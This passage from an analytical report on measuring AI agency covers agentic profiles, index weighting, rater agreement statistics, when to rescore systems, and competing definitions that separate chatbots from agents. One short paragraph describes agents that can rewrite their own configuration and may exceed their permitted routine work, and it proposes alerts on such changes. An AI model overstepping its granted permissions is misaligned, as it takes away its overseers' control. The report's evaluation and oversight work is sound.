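The more dimensions a profile has, the less likely it is that one of two systems will score higher on all of them. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and the systems never tied, the chance would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n dimensions, or one in eight for four dimensions and one in sixteen for five. The chance is higher in practice because better models tend to improve on several dimensions at once. Dung accepts that some pairs of systems can't be ranked, and doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

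### When a single index is defensible

Some uses call for a single number, such as charting a field's progress over years or pricing insurance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes mandatory tests, limits on agency in particular domains, insurance prices that reflect agency, and ceilings to prevent society-wide harm. All of these are easier to administer with an agreed measure.

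An index is safest for tracking a series of systems in which each beats the last by Dung's rule. Every index with positive weights will then rise, and the weights affect only how fast it seems to rise. From ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the plain sum rises by 30 percent, but the version that triples the weight on generality rises by 19 percent. A claim that agency is increasing could therefore be sound even though a claim that it has grown by 30 percent is not.

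In principle, an insurer with enough accident records could give the weights a meaning by estimating how much each level of autonomy or efficacy adds to the expected cost of claims. The index would then be a prediction in euros, which later claims could prove wrong. It would still measure expected losses rather than agency in general, and it would need new weights for a different line of business.

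Separate limits on each score usually work better than a limit on the total score for rules that trigger extra checks. A regulator could require human approval for any system above a certain level of efficacy, or only for those above certain levels of both efficacy and autonomy. This would apply to the dam program but not to ChatGPT-3.5.

The choice of dimensions also matters. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes measuring preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence through the model's internal representations. A ceiling based on these three dimensions alone could miss a payment card that someone connects to the scaffold, because the card doesn't change the model.

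Anyone who publishes an index should state which decision it is meant to inform, fix the weights before scoring the systems, and print the profile alongside the index. They should also try other reasonable weights and numberings and report which rankings change. If Claude and Waymo trade places, the publisher should tell readers that the index doesn't establish which of the two ranks higher.

### A profile of a coding agent

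The following profile is this report's own illustration based on public evidence, not a published rating. It describes Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 on a programmer's computer. Automatic approval is on, and the agent can reach the internet but has no passwords for live systems. Newer models are available, but METR's measurements of this one are unusually detailed.

Two of the five working dimensions have no published levels, so they get only a low, medium or high rating. The ranges cover the scores a reasonable rater could defend and aren't statistical intervals.

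| Dimension | Score | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Medium to high | An earlier Claude model used nearly all of its estimated ability when stacking blocks |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.3 to GC.4 | The model has a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks |
| Autonomy (permitted) | A.3 | A.2 to A.4 | It can take many steps from one prompt, but still asks about important choices |
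| Efficacy | E.3 | E.2 to E.4 | It changes files and runs commands directly, but has no access to live systems |
| Adaptability | Low | Low to medium | Leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out |

The goal-directedness score is inferred from Everitt and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a single kind of task. A later model in a different scaffold could behave differently.

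*How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues that goal complexity depends on the model, its memory and how much text it can consider at once, not on its tools. It describes research agents running on Opus 4.6 as making steady progress through long projects with the help of layered memory, which supports GC.4. The range extends down to GC.3 because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and METR's own adjustments would shorten the time horizon considerably.

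The autonomy score applies only to this configuration. *How are AI agents used?* likewise says that the autonomy of coding agents in general depends on how someone sets them up. A rater who thinks the programmer has to keep watching could choose A.2, and one who has seen the agent finish jobs overnight could choose A.4. A.5 would be too high because it requires a system to do everything without oversight, and Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation.

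Efficacy is uncertain mainly because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has no type of environment for software that acts directly on other software. The TrustX framework is more useful here because it separates coding assistants that only suggest code, those that edit files with approval, those that work through long jobs and may skip approvals, and those with access to live systems. The agent in this profile is the third kind. Giving it the password to a company's payment server would make it the fourth kind and probably raise its efficacy to E.4, even though the model and approval settings stayed the same.

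The adaptability score has the weakest support. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that involve no coding, so an agent that does badly at them may still cope well when a software library stops working. A better test would change a project's tools or rules partway through a job.

There is usually little public evidence about agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which collects what developers disclose about prominent agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. An outside evaluator often has to either give a wide range for a score or leave it blank, and leaving it blank is better than guessing a value in the middle of the scale.

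### Measuring agreement between raters

If two people score the same system differently, the profile partly describes the raters. The simplest check is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this can be misleading when most systems get the same score. Cohen's kappa, which *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses to compare human and automated grades of coding agents' work, corrects for agreement by chance:

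κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each rater gave each score as often as before but assigned the scores at random. Suppose two raters place the same 100 systems at either A.2 or A.3. Each puts 90 of them at A.3, and they agree on 84. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. If each had used the two levels equally often, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

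Raters can agree often but still score low once agreement is corrected for chance. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters looking for signs of "agency" in chatbots' replies agreed 72 percent of the time, but the chance-corrected figure was 0.25. For explicit references to a relationship with the user, they agreed 96 percent of the time, but the corrected figure was 0.10. According to the paper, a few disagreements can lower the corrected figure sharply when a behaviour is rare. An evaluator should therefore report both figures and test raters on systems that vary widely.

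That study used Krippendorff's alpha, which suits profiles better than Cohen's kappa. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters and with missing scores, and its ordinal version treats a gap of two levels as worse than a gap of one.

A profile should report rater agreement separately for each dimension, because a respectable overall figure can hide weak ones, as it did for three of the five attributes that Cihon and colleagues scored. Expert raters don't always agree closely. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement was feasible. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.54 and 0.51 respectively, even though extra reviews had kept the ratings of each task close together. When there is only one rater,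 as with Presgraves's scale, the reliability of the scores is unknown.

The evidence raters receive can matter more than who they are. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of AI agents from dossiers of evidence. When both the dossier and the panel of judges changed, and both panels gave a score, the scores matched exactly 84 percent of the time and were almost never more than one level apart. The ordinal alpha was 0.81. Yet the overall level matched in only 11 of 22 cases, compared with all 8 cases when only the panel changed. In more than half of the differing ratings, one panel gave a score and the other found too little evidence to give one.

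Small disagreements between raters add up when a profile combines several scores. If raters agree exactly on each dimension 84 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they produce identical five-part profiles 42 percent of the time. Publishing ranges instead of single scores helps, because two profiles that differ by one level can still be compatible.

*Trace2Eval* settled disagreements by having a third person review both raters' scores and reasons together with the work itself, then assign a reference grade. The evaluator can then check for signed bias, the average amount by which a rater's scores fall above or below the reference. A rater who is always one level too generous is easier to correct than one who errs in both directions. But because the third person has seen the original scores, agreement with the reference will tend to look better than agreement between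 independent raters.

### When to score a system again

A profile describes one configuration of a system on one date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles dynamic and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. They also ask, but don't answer, when a modified agent becomes a different agent. An evaluator can leave that question open but needs to know which scores a change could affect.

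| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool | Efficacy, including what the tool allows in combination with others; the tasks it makes possible |
| New permission or approval rule | Permitted autonomy, or efficacy if the system can now reach something new |
| New model version | Goal-directedness, goal complexity, adaptability and possible autonomy |
| New memory or other change to the scaffold | Goal complexity and adaptability |
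| Many more users, or a different kind of user | Efficacy and exercised autonomy |

If a system's spending limit rises from 300 to 30,000 euros, the evaluator needs to rescore its efficacy but doesn't need to retest how long a task it can finish. A model update requires new tests even if the product's name and settings stay the same. For minor updates, the evaluator can keep a small set of tasks near the system's limits and run those first. If the results fall outside the published range, the affected dimensions need a full test.

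Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes agents that can run code and rewrite their own configuration but are permitted to do only routine work. It compares them to an office employee who has full administrator access but uses it for a few everyday tasks. Such an agent isn't guaranteed to stay within its permissions, so the evaluator should set up an alert for any change to its configuration, tools or passwords, whoever or whatever makes the change.

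Profiles should also have an expiry date, because the way people use a system can change even when the system doesn't. Programmers who read each action before approving it in the first month may be approving actions without reading them by the sixth.

A new profile can differ from an old one even when the system hasn't changed. In *AgentStripes*, a new dossier and a new panel were enough to change half of the overall levels. The safest way to compare old and new configurations is to have the same raters score them together, from equally detailed evidence, without knowing which is which.

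## Drawing the line between chatbots and agents

A profile can show in detail how agentic a system is, but some decisions are yes-or-no. A catalogue of agents either includes a product or leaves it out, a safety rule either applies to a company or doesn't, and a software firm has to decide whether to call its product an agent. Surveys about agents also need a clear definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents to a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Two managers whose companies use the same chatbot with web search could answer differently if only one of them considers it an agent.

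A cut-off between chatbots and agents can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary, provided that whoever sets it explains where it is and what it is for. Many countries, for example, let people vote at 18. Nobody's judgement suddenly improves on that birthday, but the age limit gives election officials a rule they can check. With agents, the explanation is often missing. The programmer Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the term "agent" seem to assume that everyone shares their definition.

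### Four approaches

Bent sets three minimum requirements for an agent. Its actions must have lasting effects on its environment that somebody can observe or measure. It must pursue a goal through several planned steps and adapt to circumstances. It must keep a picture of its surroundings between interactions. In her view, simple chatbots fail all three, because they typically change nothing in their environment, react to the latest message and keep no lasting record. A thermostat changes the temperature of a room but plans nothing, so it fails too.

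These requirements are hard to apply. Whether a system's picture of its surroundings persists "between interactions" depends on what counts as an interaction. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, with its memory turned off, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. It can fill a shopping basket, and it keeps track of its surroundings from one step on a website to the next, so it could qualify if each step counts as an interaction. It would still fail if an interaction is a whole conversation.

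Bent also applies the requirements unevenly. She excludes static expert systems, which answer from fixed rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and she counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although it can't improve with experience. She treats language models with tools as an edge case whose classification depends on how developers built the system. This is reasonable but leaves open how to classify many of today's products.

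Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by whether programmers or the model choose the next step. In a *workflow*, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code, including where models and tools are used. In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems". A program that always searches for flights, then hotels, then museum tickets is a workflow, while the Lisbon assistant is an agent because it chooses its own next search.

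This distinction is useful to engineers because workflows are more predictable, while agents suit tasks where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. Anthropic adds that many applications need neither, because a single call to a model, with retrieved documents and examples, is usually enough.

However, some of the designs that Anthropic lists as workflows look like agents. In one, a central model divides a task into parts that nobody defined beforehand and assigns them to other models. In another, one model evaluates another's work in a loop and can decide whether more searches are necessary. Both let a model make some of the choices that are supposed to distinguish an agent. The difference seems to be a matter of degree, based on the share of decisions that the code leaves to the model.

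For its February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic defined an agent much more broadly, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A system in which a model calls a payment tool at a fixed point in a workflow is an agent under this definition but not under the earlier one. Anthropic describes the new definition as compatible with Willison's, which says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", but it is broader because it requires neither a loop nor a goal.

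Kapoor and colleagues decline to draw a line because so many definitions already exist, but they still had to label the systems in their own experiments. In their comparison of programming agents, they described a model that answers once as having "no agent architecture". They counted programs that simply call a model again when its code fails among their "simple baseline agents". A few lines of retry code therefore separated an agent from a non-agent. Their conclusions concerned cost and accuracy and didn't depend on the label. Researchers who describe each system fully can often do without a line between chatbots and agents.

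### How the AI Agent Index chose 30 systems

Staufer and colleagues couldn't do without one, because they had to decide which products to document. Their index, published in February 2026, describes systems as they were at the end of 2025. A system had to meet all four of these agency criteria:

| Criterion | What the system must do | How the researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | It does most tasks alone but may rely on people for critical decisions |
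| Goal complexity | Break a high-level objective into subgoals and plan for it | It reliably makes at least three autonomous tool calls without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its environment directly, not just converse | It has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks | It is versatile across related tasks |

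A system also had to meet at least one of three criteria for importance: it attracted many searches or GitHub stars, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and capable of general-purpose work.

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then checked them against the criteria and kept 30. Twelve of these are chat applications, five are browser-based agents and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks.

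A system could be excluded from the index for reasons that had little to do with agency, so its absence is not evidence that it has little agency. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot because it does only coding. They included Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertises for coding, because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing and running code. The bank's trading program would be excluded because it is private and does only one kind of work, however much money it controls.

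Some of the thresholds are less exact than they appear. Staufer and colleagues take their autonomy requirement from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and equate it with the second of Feng and colleagues' five levels. But at that level the user and the agent share the planning and the work, whereas the requirement describes a system that does most of the work alone. The word "reliably" in the tool-call test is also hard to support, because the researchers ran no experiments and relied on public documents and demonstrations. A product demonstration shows that a system can do something once, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

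Requiring all four criteria also makes it easy to exclude a system by mistake. Suppose researchers judge each criterion correctly nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent. A system that meets all four would then pass only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Staufer and colleagues reduced this risk by studying ambiguous candidates in full before making a final decision.

The previous edition of the AI Agent Index was broader. Its *Further Details* page for 2024 lists 67 systems, selected using the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It left out language models on their own and most frameworks for building agents. It gave each named product one entry, even if its versions used different models, which is sensible for a catalogue but too coarse for an agentic profile.

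Most of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or using a computer. The 2025 edition excludes systems that do only one kind of work, because its researchers wanted to study fewer systems in more depth. The fall from 67 to 30 therefore doesn't mean there were fewer agents. According to the AI Agent Index, developers were deploying them at a steadily increasing rate.

### A chat window is only an interface

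The 12 chat applications show why "chatbot or agent?" is a poor question. A chat window is a way of giving instructions, and it reveals very little about what the system can do with them. Staufer and colleagues classify Claude Code as a chat application and describe its interface as a "chatbot in terminal", but it can edit files and run commands. The index entry for ChatGPT Agent also describes its interface as "overall a chatbot", although the system can operate a browser and a terminal. ChatGPT-3.5 had a similar window but could affect the world only through its readers.

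Some of the most autonomous systems in the index involve less conversation. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business creates an agent by filling in a template. A change in a database can then trigger the agent, which can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues place Breeze at the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels when the agent is in use, but at the first three levels while someone is designing it.

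A single chat window can cover very different levels of agency. ChatGPT may answer one message with text and the next by taking actions on a website. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have real-world consequences. A notice such as "this request can send emails without asking you" would be more useful than calling the product an agent, because many of its replies would still be only text.

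### Five cases

Comparing definitions is easier with particular systems. Consider these five:

- A plain chatbot answers messages. It has no tools and no memory between conversations.
- A search chatbot can also search the web, read pages and search again, but it can't change anything.
- A shop's complaints workflow always follows the same path. One model sorts each email, another drafts a reply, and a third calls a refund tool if the customer is owed money.
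- A coding agent plans its own work and edits files, but asks for permission before every action.
- A companion app starts up on a timer several times a day, writes a message based on what it remembers about the user, and sends it.

Some of the answers below are debatable, because the definitions leave room for judgement.

| System | Bent's minimum requirements | Anthropic's earlier line: the model directs its own steps | Anthropic's 2026 line: it has tools for taking actions | The 2025 index's agency criteria |
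|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Search chatbot | Probably not | Borderline | Yes | No |
| Complaints workflow | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users can turn off approval |
| Companion app | Unclear | Probably not | Depends on how it sends messages | No |

The plain chatbot isn't an agent under any of the definitions, and the coding agent is one under most of them. The definitions differ most on the search chatbot and the workflow.

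Whether the search chatbot is an agent depends mainly on whether reading counts as acting. Feng and colleagues list fetching information from a website as an example of an agent's action, and a web search also fits Anthropic's 2026 definition because it calls an outside service. But reading a page doesn't change it, so the chatbot probably fails Bent's requirement of a lasting effect. Staufer and colleagues require write access, and they distinguish the web search features of ChatGPT and Claude from browser agents because those features mostly retrieve and summarise. Under Anthropic's earlier distinction, it depends on whether the model decides for itself when to search again.

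The complaints workflow can give away the shop's money, but none of its models chooses the path. It has more effect on the world than the search chatbot but makes fewer decisions. It would also fail the index's criteria, although many of the 13 business platforms in the index are tools for building workflows. They qualify because Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up on each platform. A platform can therefore be in the index even if most of its customers don't build anything that meets the criteria.

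The coding agent shows a problem with requiring "autonomous" tool calls. If a person has to approve every call, arguably none of them is autonomous. Claude Code is still in the index, and its users can turn approval off. An otherwise identical product without that option might fail the criterion, even though it could do the same work. The criterion therefore depends partly on what the product permits as well as what it can do.

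The companion app is the only one of the five that contacts people without a request or an incoming email, but this doesn't help it qualify as an agent under any of the four definitions, because none of them depends on who starts the activity. Starting without a prompt does matter in Dung's account of minimal autonomy, though it's debatable whether a message triggered by a timer counts as unprompted. Whether the app meets Anthropic's 2026 definition depends on a software detail that doesn't change the message the user receives. The app has a tool for taking actions if the model calls a tool to send each message, but not if the app simply forwards the model's text.

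### Legal and official definitions

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and has no separate category for agents. According to the law firm Linklaters, its definition of an AI system includes being machine-based, operating with "varying levels of autonomy", and inferring from input how to generate outputs. Adapting after deployment is optional. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and the Lisbon assistant, and it sets no level of autonomy that separates the two.

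EU officials have since confirmed that the Act applies to agents. According to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), the Commission considers agents AI systems because they typically combine a general-purpose AI model with some form of interface. The same reasoning covers most chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

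Degrees of agency do matter elsewhere in the Act. The European Commission explains that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when officials judge whether it poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models have extra duties to manage risk, including risks from the models' use in agents. This avoids the need to define an agent, but its weakness is that officials judge the model, while much of a system's efficacy comes from permissions that someone else grants later. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

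The Act's transparency rules draw a different line, based on whether a system interacts with people. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive AI systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The industry body AAIF notes an exception when this is already obvious, and reports that the Commission's guidance gives both agents and chatbots as examples. A plain chatbot therefore has to identify itself, while the bank's trading program, which is much more agentic but doesn't interact with people, does not. The rule exists to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a person.

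In the United States, official work on agents has concentrated on security and technical standards. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January, sought advice on how to measure and improve security when people develop and deploy these systems, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to "AI agents capable of autonomous actions". That phrase conveys the general idea, but an inspector couldn't use it to classify the coding agent that needs permission for everything.

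None of this shows whether a system is an agent in the traditional legal sense, with authority to act for someone. Bent mentions a separate term, "agentiality", which an advocacy group uses for how far a system is authorised to represent its user. A hotel that receives a booking from the Lisbon assistant may care more about the assistant's authority than about how well it plans.

Companies already disagree about whether to treat software acting for a user like that user or like an automated visitor. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and needn't follow those restrictions. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

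### The cost of getting it wrong

If the line is set too low, systems that don't need attention count as agents. By Anthropic's 2026 definition, a search box with a language model behind it could qualify. A definition this broad caused little trouble in a study of tool calls, because researchers could sort the calls afterwards by risk and autonomy. It would have meant much more work for the AI Agent Index, which has 45 pieces of information on each system. The 30 systems in the index required 1,350 entries, and all 95 candidates would have required 4,275.

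A line set too high excludes systems that need only one more permission to cross it. For example, a travel assistant that can search but can't write to anything fails the index's test. If its user then connects an email account, the assistant can send messages to anyone. Such additions are easy to make. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A safety rule with a high line should therefore also cover systems that a user could move over the line by changing a setting.

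The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a review costs a regulator 2,000 euros and prevents an average of 100,000 euros of damage when a product needs it, the review is worth doing whenever the chance that the product needs it is above 2,000/100,000, or 2 percent. The regulator should then set a low line and accept many unnecessary reviews. If each review cost 50,000 euros, the chance would have to be above 50 percent, and a much higher line would make sense. A system with the same agentic profile could reasonably fall above the first line and below the second.

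Developers can also design products to fall on either side of a line, especially one that involves counting. Suppose a law applied to any system that makes three tool calls without approval. A developer could combine searching, booking and paying into a single tool called "arrange trip", and the Lisbon assistant would then need only one call. Another developer could add a meaningless "continue" button after every second call. A company that wanted to advertise an agent could split one search into three calls. Staufer and colleagues had less reason to worry about this because their index imposes no legal duties, but a regulator who copied their test would need to.

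A rule based on results is harder to evade, because renaming or combining tools wouldn't change them. An inspector could give the system a request, then record everything it changes before a person next makes a real decision. "Arrange trip" would count as a booking and a payment, however many calls it took, and pressing "continue" wouldn't count as a decision if the user had nothing to judge. This test takes more work than counting calls, and inspectors would sometimes disagree about what a real decision is.
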